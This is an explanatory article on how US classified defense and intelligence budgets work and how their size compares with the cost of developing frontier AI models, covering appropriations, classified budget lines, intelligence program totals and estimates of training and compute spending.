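# Frontier AI spending compared with the size of US classified budgets

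## What is a classified budget, and what would it mean to hide an AI program in one?

A classified budget is public money that a government spends on purposes it keeps secret. In the United States, it pays for intelligence agencies and secret military programs, and journalists often call it the black budget. Much of it is included in the published budget of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The published documents list amounts for many of these programs but don't describe them.

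Developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now costs sums of a similar order to US classified budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding puts the Pentagon's request for "classified programs" at $89.9 billion for fiscal year (FY) 2025. Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The US government could therefore conceivably build its own frontier model with money it already spends in secret. Hiding the program would require room in the classified budget, and the people who watch that budget would have to miss the program or be unable to talk about it.

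### How Congress provides the money

Two kinds of law govern defense money each year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets up or continues programs and lists dollar amounts for them in its tables, but it does not grant the power to spend, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on that act explains. That power comes from appropriations acts. The appropriations committee in each chamber has 12 subcommittees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations, the defense subcommittee covers the military services and intelligence, a second covers military construction, and a third covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. A secret program that needs both researchers and a large new building could therefore involve more than one subcommittee.

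An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) describes how that authority becomes spending. The President's budget office releases the authority to the agency, often by quarter or by project. The agency then signs a contract, which creates an obligation. When the agency pays the bill, the payment is an outlay, which is what the government means by spending. Suppose Congress appropriates $3 billion for a computing center in FY2027 (the year that began on October 1, 2026). The agency might sign contracts for $2 billion that year and pay out $500 million. The center's FY2027 figure could then correctly be given as $3 billion in budget authority, $2 billion in obligations or $500 million in outlays.

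Of the new budget authority in the President's FY2027 request, 22% would not be paid out until later years. Payments tend to lag furthest for construction and major purchases, because agencies must generally request enough in the first year to complete a usable piece of the project, even if the work takes several years. For ordinary operations, they request one year's needs at a time. A data center that the government builds would therefore tend to appear as one large sum at the start, while computing that it rents could appear as a yearly bill. AI companies mostly report what they spent in a period, so their figures are not quite comparable with budget authority.

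Budget figures also change during the budget process. The President requests one amount, Congress enacts another, and the agency later records what it used. If Congress has not finished by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that lets agencies keep operating at roughly the previous year's rate, which does little to fund a large new program. Congress also provides some money outside the annual appropriations acts. A reconciliation law, which Congress passes under special budget procedures, gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement on FY2026 defense appropriations.

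Whatever the route, agencies may spend money only for purposes that the law specifies, and only up to the amount it sets. An official can therefore lawfully hide a program by keeping its purpose out of the public tables, but spending on a purpose that Congress never approved is illegal.

### Classified lines

Classified money is mainly in three types of Pentagon account. Operation and maintenance (O&M) covers running costs. Procurement covers weapons and equipment. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) covers new technology. An AI program could plausibly draw on all three, with RDT&E paying for developing the model, procurement for chips, and O&M for electricity and running the finished system.

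The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a public list of research spending, includes both named and classified programs. The Army's High Performance Computing Modernization Program, with $215 million requested for FY2027, is listed with a name and an identifying number that a reader can use to look for more about it. Other entries are labeled "Classified Programs" and have the line number 999 and an identifying number made entirely of nines. The largest of these is the Air Force's, at $29.1 billion requested for FY2027. It shows which service is requesting the money, from which account, and that the money is for "operational system development", a late stage of research. In another table, an entry has "Classified Organization" in place of the agency's name.

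Adding up these lines gives the total that the Pentagon labels as classified. The Congressional Research Service warns that the documents may also include classified programs without identifying them as such, so this total may leave out some classified money.

### Intelligence budgets and money that passes through

Intelligence spending is divided between two budgets. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) serves the country's policymakers and pays for the whole of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the strategic work of bodies such as the National Security Agency. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) supports military operations. Under a working rule in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgeting, an activity that serves several departments or agencies belongs mainly to the NIP, and one that meets a need unique to the Pentagon belongs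 mainly to the MIP. Some programs draw on both. By that rule, an AI model for the whole intelligence community would belong mainly to the NIP, and one for planning air strikes mainly to the MIP.

The government publishes only the totals for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) and the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The law requires it to disclose the NIP request, and the Pentagon releases the MIP total by choice.

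Adding the NIP, the MIP and the Pentagon's classified lines doesn't give the total secret budget, because the same dollar can appear in more than one of them. "NIP" describes what money is for, while a classified line is a way of writing an entry in the Pentagon's budget. The clearest case is the CIA, whose money belongs to the NIP but appears in the Pentagon's budget "for secrecy reasons", according to a 1996 government commission on intelligence.

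Pass-through funding is money that one body requests and another uses. Most publicly visible pass-through funding is in the Air Force budget, where officials call it "non-blue" after the color of their uniform. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* traces the practice back more than six decades and puts the FY2027 request at $52.3 billion. The magazine also gives a figure for the classified spending of the Air Force and Space Force. Adding the two figures would probably count many dollars twice, because an unspecified part of the Pentagon's classified money is itself pass-through funding.

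### Special access programs

A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with tighter security than its classification level alone would require, such as polygraph tests or a restricted list of people allowed to know about it. The term describes access to the program, not how its funding appears in the budget. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a policy research group, distinguishes three degrees of secrecy. The Pentagon admits that an acknowledged program exists, but keeps the existence of an unacknowledged program secret. A waived program is also exempt from the normal reports to Congress.

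The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy* gives the B-21 bomber as an example of an acknowledged program. The bomber's technical details are secret, but its funding is mostly open. The article reports that funding for unacknowledged programs is either classified or deliberately hidden elsewhere in the budget. Hidden funding fits the warning about unlabeled programs, and a search limited to lines marked "Classified Programs" could miss it.

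Intelligence spending, which is the NIP and MIP together, partly overlaps with the Pentagon's classified budget lines. The CIA's budget falls in both categories. The classified lines also include secret weapons, which aren't intelligence spending, and intelligence spending also includes unclassified work. Special access programs make up part of the classified lines, but some fall outside them because their budgets are published.

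| Example | NIP or MIP money? | In a Pentagon classified line? | Pentagon special access program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA | Yes, NIP | Yes, as pass-through funding | No; intelligence agencies have a similar system of their own |
| An openly listed military intelligence system | Yes, MIP | No | Usually not |
| The B-21 bomber | No | Mostly not | Yes, acknowledged |
| A weapon whose existence is secret | Usually not | Yes, or under another label | Often, unacknowledged |

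### What a frontier AI program consists of

In this comparison, a frontier AI program is an effort to develop a model about as capable as the best from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Buying access to one of their models for use on a secret network is a much smaller undertaking. A frontier program's cost depends heavily on which of three things one counts.

The narrowest measure of spending on an AI model is the cost of the final training run, the single computation that produces the released model. News stories about what a model "cost" often give this figure.

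R&D compute is a wider measure that covers all the computing a lab uses to develop models, including experiments, failed attempts, data generation and the final run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. A government that budgeted for the final run alone would be assuming that somebody else had already done the experiments and would hand over the results. That might be realistic if a lab cooperated, but otherwise R&D compute is the better measure. It still excludes staff and computing for purposes other than R&D, which Epoch AI puts in separate categories in its breakdown of company spending.

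Data centers, the buildings full of chips where the computing happens, are capital spending, which is money for assets that last for years. The company that owns a data center may not be the one that uses it. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's work on who uses AI chips. Only part of the construction boom serves the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The technology industry's construction spending is therefore far more than the price of one program. Adding the cost of a data center to the rent that a lab pays for it would also count the same expense twice, since the owner recovers the cost through the rent.

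### Who would have to notice

A program can be secret from almost everyone, or from nearly everyone outside a few offices. This difference matters for hiding an AI program, so this section distinguishes four levels of notice.

1. The public, including journalists and foreign governments, has the published budget. It can see classified lines and the intelligence totals.
2. Congress at large means the members who vote on the defense bills without sitting on a committee that oversees secret programs. The public tables they vote on have the same bare entries. Changes to classified programs go into a classified annex, a separate secret document.
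3. The cleared committees are the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees of the House and Senate. They have jurisdiction over the programs behind the classified lines. The intelligence committees, for instance, receive classified books that justify the NIP program by program.
4. A few leaders hear about waived special access programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary of Defense may withhold details from the defense committees but must then give them to each committee's chair and senior minority member. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight people.

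A classified program is normally invisible at the first two levels and entirely familiar at the third, and no one has to break a rule for this to happen.

### Why fitting and going unnoticed are separate questions

Suppose officials want to put a new AI project costing $1 billion a year inside a classified budget line of $50 billion. The project would be only 2% of the line, but the $50 billion already pays for satellites, aircraft and people. Unless Congress raises the line to $51 billion, the project fits only if $1 billion can be cut from existing work, whose managers would probably object.

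The public would see the line rise by 2%, or not change at all. If the line normally moves by $2 billion or $3 billion a year, no outsider could pick the project out, and neither could most members of Congress. But staff on a cleared committee could hardly miss it if their classified papers divided the $50 billion among 200 projects. The average project would then cost $250 million, and the new one, at $1 billion, would be four times that size and have no history. If the Secretary of Defense made it a waived program, the committee chairs and senior minority members would know about it, but most of their colleagues might not. The project's 2% share of the line is therefore a poor guide to whether the committees would find out.

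If a much larger project added $30 billion of AI spending to the same line, and nothing in the line were cut, the total would rise to $80 billion. The public would see the increase but not what it paid for. The real budget contains a smaller increase of this kind. The Air Force's largest classified research line was $19.4 billion for FY2026, counting both the enacted annual money and planned reconciliation money, and the Department of War requested $29.1 billion for FY2027. The public tables show that increase of nearly $10 billion, but not whether any of it is for AI.

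## How large are the US classified budgets?

For FY2027, the President requested $131.9 billion for intelligence. The Pentagon's request for the same year probably includes between $114 billion and $133 billion in lines labeled as classified. Much of this money is counted in both figures. Without the double counting, the combined total could be between about $130 billion and $210 billion, and public documents don't allow a much closer estimate.

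All of these are requests. The Senate's defense spending bill was still a draft on November 19, 2026, seven weeks into the fiscal year, as Lawrence reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026).

### The intelligence totals

The National Intelligence Program (NIP) request for FY2027 is $81.9 billion, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service reported that the President requested the same amount for the NIP in FY2026, along with $33.6 billion for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP).

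The MIP request then rose by $16.4 billion, or 49%, to $50.0 billion for FY2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* offers almost no explanation for the increase, describing the total as "aligned to strategic priorities". People without access to classified information cannot tell what the extra money is for.

Congress often, but not always, provides close to what the President requests for intelligence. For FY2024, the President requested $72.4 billion for the NIP, according to the news site Executive Gov, and Congress eventually provided $76.5 billion, including supplemental money. For FY2025, the request was $73.4 billion, and Congress provided $73.3 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The MIP request for that year was $28.2 billion, and Edwards's *DOD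 Reveals $27.8B FY25 Topline Budget for Military Intelligence Program* (2025) reports a final budget of $27.8 billion.

The FY2026 MIP fell further short of its request, by 8%. Congress appropriated $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), even though it gave defense as a whole $8.4 billion more than requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The FY2027 MIP request is $19.1 billion, or 62%, more than the FY2026 appropriation, and the FY2026 shortfall is a reason not to assume that Congress will grant all of it.

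The Church Committee, a Senate committee formed in 1975 to investigate the intelligence agencies, recommended publishing the total intelligence budget. The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted the government to publish the amount for each agency as well, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2007 law requires ODNI to disclose only the total appropriated for the NIP, within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. ODNI first disclosed a budget request in February 2011.

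### Counting the lines labeled classified

The other public measure is the sum of the Pentagon's classified budget lines, which the Congressional Research Service put at $89.9 billion for the FY2025 request. That was 10.6% of the Pentagon's discretionary request, the money it sought through the annual appropriations acts. Some of these lines belong to the military services and others to defense agencies such as the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites.

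Repeating the count for FY2027 requires three public Department of War documents: the R-1 for research, *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) for purchases, and *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026) for running costs.

Research spending is the most relevant to developing an AI model, and it is also the easiest to count because the Department of War totals its classified research lines itself. They came to $35.3 billion in FY2025 and $37.2 billion in FY2026. The FY2026 total includes $31.6 billion that Congress enacted in the annual act and $5.5 billion that the Pentagon planned to use from the 2025 reconciliation law. The FY2027 request is $58.7 billion, up $21.5 billion (58%) from FY2026.

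Classified research has grown a great deal in dollars, but the Pentagon's whole research budget grew even faster. Classified lines therefore fell from 25% of that budget in FY2025 to 18% in FY2026 and 17% in the FY2027 request. Much of the growth in unclassified research depends on reconciliation funding. The administration requested $124.9 billion of its FY2027 research money through reconciliation, which would require a separate law. It requested all of the classified research money through ordinary appropriations, where classified lines make up 27% of the research total.

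The Army and the Navy account for little of this money, with classified research requests of $0.5 billion and $2.8 billion for FY2027. The other $55.4 billion is for the Air Force, the Space Force and the defense agencies.

Air & Space Forces Magazine has compiled classified totals for the Air Force and the Space Force that cover every type of account. The Air Force's total rises from $48.0 billion in FY2026 to $57.0 billion in the FY2027 request, and the Space Force's from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion. Together they reach $74.3 billion, an increase of $19.8 billion. A table in the magazine's *How '27 Budget Requests Compare* confirms this increase. The text accompanying the totals puts it at nearly $9 billion, which is the increase for the Air Force alone.

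Most of the growth seems to be in research. Even if the two services had all $55.4 billion of the classified research money outside the Army and Navy, they would still have $18.9 billion in classified money for equipment, operations and other costs. The same calculation gives $20.7 billion for FY2026, so there is no sign of rapid growth in these other accounts. Such growth would matter for a program that had to buy large numbers of chips as well as pay researchers.

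These figures allow a rough FY2027 update of the Congressional Research Service's $89.9 billion count. Subtracting the magazine's FY2025 figure for the Air Force and Space Force ($50.4 billion) from that count leaves about $39.5 billion for the rest of the Pentagon. This remainder is approximate because the $89.9 billion was a request and the magazine's figure may not be. If the rest of the Pentagon still had $39.5 billion in classified lines in FY2027, the total would be about $114 billion. If those lines had grown as fast as those of the Air Force and Space Force, it would be about $133 billion.

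The classified share of the budget can be used to check the lower figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion. If 10.6% of that were for classified lines, as in the FY2025 request, they would come to $114 billion. The match gives the lower figure some support, but it depends on the classified share having stayed the same, and the committee's bill leaves out military construction. A much safer claim is that the FY2027 total is at least $77.6 billion, which includes only the Air Force and Space Force figure and the classified research of the Army and Navy.

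### Why the totals overlap

Suppose Congress gives the CIA $1 billion for a research project and puts the money in one of the Air Force's classified research lines. That $1 billion is then part of five totals: the NIP, the Air Force's pass-through funding, the Air Force's classified total, the Pentagon's classified research total, and the Congressional Research Service's count of labeled lines. Adding those totals together would count the same $1 billion five times.

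The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, requested $45.1 billion for FY2025 in pass-through money, which goes to other organizations. All but about $0.3 billion of it was in the Air Force's part of the budget. For FY2026 the department requested $51.5 billion and Congress approved $48.3 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The FY2027 request is $52.3 billion. Pass-through money has fallen from 17.5% of the department's budget in FY2025 to 13.4% of the FY2027 request because the rest of the budget has grown much faster. Members of Congress have tried and failed several times to move this money out of the Air Force's accounts.

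In FY2025, the Air Force's classified programs came to $45.0 billion and its pass-through request to $44.9 billion. These can't be exactly the same money, because the Air Force has secret aircraft and weapons of its own, and some pass-through money may be in lines without the classified label. The Pentagon doesn't publish how much the two overlap.

Under the FY2027 request, the Air Force and Space Force would have at least $22.0 billion of classified money for their own use. This minimum assumes that all $52.3 billion of the pass-through request is in classified lines, and they would have more if some of it were elsewhere. The same calculation gives a minimum of $6.3 billion for FY2026 and about $5 billion for FY2025, so most of the new classified money appears to be for the military's own programs. An AI project run by the Space Force would be in a part of the budget that may nearly triple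 in a year, while one run by the CIA would have to compete for money in an NIP whose request hasn't changed.

The Space Force's classified programs grew by $10.8 billion and the MIP by $16.4 billion. Some of the first increase could also be part of the second, but no public document shows how much.

Because of these unknowns, the combined total is a range, from barely more than the $131.9 billion for the NIP and MIP to about $212 billion. At the low end, nearly every labeled line is intelligence money already included in the $131.9 billion. At the high end, only the pass-through money is counted in both the labeled lines and the NIP and MIP, so the total is $131.9 billion plus the higher estimate for labeled lines, minus $52.3 billion. The actual total is probably well inside the range, because the classified lines certainly include both secret weapons and a good deal of military intelligence.

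| Measure | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $73.3B enacted | $81.9B requested | $81.9B |
| Military Intelligence Program | $27.8B enacted | $30.9B enacted | $50.0B |
| Pentagon classified research | $35.3B actual | $37.2B enacted, including planned reconciliation money | $58.7B |
| Air Force and Space Force classified programs, all accounts | $50.4B budgeted | $54.6B budgeted | $74.3B |
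| Pass-through funding in the Air Force Department's budget | $45.1B requested | $48.3B enacted | $52.3B |
| All Pentagon lines labeled classified | $89.9B requested | About $94B–$97B (estimate) | About $114B–$133B (estimate) |
| Intelligence and labeled lines, without double counting | About $101B–$146B (estimate) | About $113B–$162B (estimate) | About $132B–$212B (estimate) |

The estimates for FY2025 and FY2026 mix requested and enacted amounts, so they are rougher than the other figures.

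### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

The armed services committees of both chambers have approved versions of the annual authorization bill that match the President's overall discretionary request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both versions would authorize about $250 billion, or 28%, more than Congress did for FY2026. The Senate's draft appropriations bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That total includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time mandatory money.

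Congress could approve a generous total without approving the classified increases. It could move money from a secret program to missiles, and only the classified annex would show the cut. The public usually finds out later. The Pentagon's April 2026 research tables list what Congress enacted for FY2026, including the classified lines. If the department keeps this format, the FY2028 tables will show how much of the $58.7 billion Congress provided for classified research.

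### What the totals leave out

The Navy has the clearest examples of secret research without the "Classified Programs" label. The Department of War lists at least eight Navy and Marine Corps research programs under code names such as Pilot Fish, Chalk Coral and Retract Maple. Their FY2027 requests total $4.6 billion, including $1.3 billion for Pilot Fish, compared with $2.8 billion for the Navy's labeled classified lines. Counting only the labeled lines therefore misses well over half of the Navy's secret research. Each code-named program has its own published amount, so outsiders can follow its cost from year to year.

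Some classified funding is also requested outside the annual budget. In June 2026, the administration requested an extra $67.1 billion for FY2026, mostly for munitions and military operations. The request included $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). The annual totals don't include this $12.1 billion, which is about a third of the size of the Pentagon's classified research budget for the year.

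No one can estimate from public documents how much money the Pentagon hides under ordinary-sounding labels. The count of labeled lines also covers only the Pentagon's budget, so it leaves out secret work at other departments, such as parts of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program. The government's secret budget may therefore be larger than the totals suggest.

### The leaked budget for 2013

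The only detailed breakdown of the NIP to become public is in the secret budget request for FY2013, which Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, gave to journalists. Barton Gellman and Greg Miller described it in The Washington Post in August 2013. The newspaper published only part of the document, after officials warned that some details could expose intelligence sources.

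The request was for $52.6 billion. The last column of the table shows what each agency would receive in FY2027 if it had kept the same share of the NIP. These amounts are only illustrative because the shares have surely changed in 14 years.

| Agency or program | FY2013 request | Share of the NIP | Same share of the FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | $14.7B | 28% | $22.9B |
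| National Security Agency | $10.8B | 21% | $16.8B |
| National Reconnaissance Office | $10.3B | 20% | $16.0B |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps | $4.9B | 9% | $7.6B |
| General Defense Intelligence Program, the Pentagon's broader work for the NIP | $4.4B | 8% | $6.9B |
| Everything else | $7.5B | 14% | $11.7B |

The CIA's share surprised many people, because outside estimates had been much lower. The main lesson for an AI program is that a single agency's budget is much smaller than the published total. A program costing $10 billion a year would take up 12% of the FY2027 NIP request, but about 60% of the National Security Agency's illustrative $16.8 billion if that agency had to pay for it alone.

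The leaked document covered only the NIP. Congress appropriated $19.2 billion for the MIP that year, and automatic budget cuts reduced it to $18.6 billion, according to ODNI. No comparable breakdown of the MIP has become public.

### The long trend

The best series for the years before 2011 comes from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. It covers the Pentagon's classified acquisition funding, which includes research and procurement but not running costs, so its figures are lower than a full count would be.

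Classified acquisition funding was $19.7 billion in FY1988, near the end of the Cold War, or $29.4 billion in FY2007 prices. It then fell to its post-Cold War low in FY1995. By FY2007 the Pentagon was requesting $30.1 billion, slightly more than the 1988 amount after inflation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon's Black Budget Soars to Cold War Heights*.

The Pentagon requested $35.8 billion for classified acquisition in FY2010, more than double the FY1995 level after inflation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom*. More than 80% of it was in the Air Force's budget, with about $17 billion for procurement and $12 billion for research. Those sums were more than 40% of the Air Force's planned spending in each category.

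The FY2027 request for classified research, excluding procurement, is $58.7 billion. If Congress approves it, classified research alone will receive more funding than classified research and procurement together did in FY2010, which was about $54 billion after adjusting for the rise in consumer prices of roughly half since then.

The MIP budget shows the same acceleration over a shorter period. It grew by $12.3 billion between FY2013 and FY2026, without adjusting for inflation, and the FY2027 request would add $19.1 billion in a single year.

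## What does a frontier AI program cost?

The often-quoted figure of tens of billions of dollars is accurate for some frontier AI costs but far too high for others. The training run that produces a model can cost a few hundred million dollars. In 2024 and 2025, a leading lab spent roughly $4 billion to $8 billion a year on all the computing used to develop its models, and at late-2026 rates it probably spends $20 billion or more a year. A leading lab's whole computing bill, which includes serving customers, is now about $40 billion to $50 billion a year. A data center that supplies one gigawatt of power to its computers costs about $40 billion to build. Only the combined construction plans of the largest technology companies reach hundreds of billions.

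### The final training run

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Anyone who knows how many operations a run took can estimate its cost from the speed and price of the chips:

Cost = operations ÷ (effective operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The calculation has to use the chips' effective speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their advertised speed. Utilization is the share of the advertised speed that they achieve.

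In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) apply this formula to recent models. They use Nvidia's H800 as the standard chip, with an advertised speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They assume 15% to 35% utilization during the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

With inputs in the middle of those ranges, a run of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) costs $253 million. At 25% utilization, each chip performs about 247 trillion useful operations per second, so the run needs 112 million chip-hours, at $2.25 each. This would take about three months on 50,000 chips.

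| Inputs for 10²⁶ operations | Utilization | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 35% | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| Middle | 25% | $2.25 | 112 million | $253 million |
| Most expensive | 15% | $3.00 | 187 million | $562 million |

OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on the price. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, another Nvidia chip, to 1.74 million. Its computing budget that year was about $17 billion. If its capacity averaged the equivalent of 1.07 million H100s, it paid about $1.80 per chip-hour, which is within the range. With all the capacity it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have finished the 10²⁶ run in under three days.

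Other choices can move the cost away from the middle case. The H800 moves data more slowly than the otherwise similar H100, so a US program using H100s might get more computation from each chip. If each chip performs 400 trillion effective operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run costs $174 million. Some developers also train with less precise numbers, which raises the chip's advertised speed by about 50% and could cut the cost by a third.

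Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, raises the cost because it uses the chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for it in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If half of the 10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, which falls in both ranges, the middle estimate would rise from $253 million to about $440 million.

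### How large the runs are

The number of operations is usually the most uncertain input. According to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), most published figures are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If an outside estimate of 10²⁶ operations is off by a factor of 30, the middle-case cost could be anywhere from $8 million to $7.6 billion. A figure from the developer is therefore far more useful than an outside estimate.

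In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some were well below that figure and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

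The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. The disclosure therefore puts the typical Claude run at no more than a few hundred million dollars, but it doesn't limit the cost of the most expensive one.

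McCandlish also said that Anthropic had recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, because a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some capable models. A run at the lower threshold costs about $25 million with the middle inputs.

Older forecasts were much higher. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 45 models and found that the cost of frontier training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. With the middle inputs above, a run reaches $1 billion at about 4×10²⁶ operations. Some of the largest 2026 models may have come close to that or passed it, but Anthropic's figures show that a developer can reach the frontier for less.

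Cottier and colleagues also found that cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on the wear and energy use of chips the developer owns. A government with its own chips might therefore assign a lower cost to the same run, but it would first have to buy them.

### The experiments behind the run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6%, or roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and other research. To check whether this split was unusual, Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

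The researchers took each Chinese company's R&D compute spending over a 12-month period from its accounts. They then used the cost formula to estimate the cost of the final training runs for the models it released in a period starting one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's development some months before release. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices, utilization rates and, where a company had disclosed too little, numbers of operations.

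| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. The 12.2% figure is somewhat too low, because the experiments that went into Hailuo could not also be removed. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its spending figure leaves out hardware that the company owns.

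The shares measure spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail or sit idle while researchers look at results, so final runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size, and each spent at least three-quarters of its R&D compute money on work other than final runs. At their ratios, a developer whose final runs cost $253 million a year would spend between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion on R&D compute. A government that had to do its own experiments would need to spend roughly four to ten times what its final runs cost.

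### Following a leader

A developer that trails the leaders can skip some of the experiments by reading published research, hearing rumors about what works, or studying how a leading model behaves. It can also train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Even knowing that something is possible can save money, because researchers can stop exploring the alternatives.

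If companies that follow the leading AI developers can spend less on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, although the two Chinese companies were training smaller and less capable models.

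An even cheaper option is to download a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that others can run the model on their own computers. The best of these models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An agency that accepted this delay could avoid the cost of training and pay only for the computers that run the model. However, anyone else, including foreign governments, could download the same model.

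The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling too. Kaplan and McCandlish attribute much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $253 million to train would cost about $42 million a year later and $7 million the year after that.

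That helps a program that aims to match today's best model more than one that has to keep up with the leading labs, because the labs use the same improvements to build stronger models. A program that has to keep up would need new money every year, and the amount would rise as long as the labs' spending kept growing.

A lab can also improve a model after the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The difference came from reinforcement learning. A government that obtained a lab's partly trained model could therefore skip the first stage and still improve the model for its own purposes.

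### A leading lab's yearly bill

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock listing contain the best public figures on what a frontier lab spends. Its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the third-quarter expense at $9.86 billion, 77% more than in the second quarter. Those figures imply about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, so the quarterly expense nearly tripled between the first quarter and the third.

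At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this growth with a threefold yearly increase at OpenAI, which started from a higher level and has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Anthropic's recent computing bill was higher partly because it bought some capacity in a hurry. It bought about $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A government program that had to rent a lot of computing at short notice would probably pay extra too.

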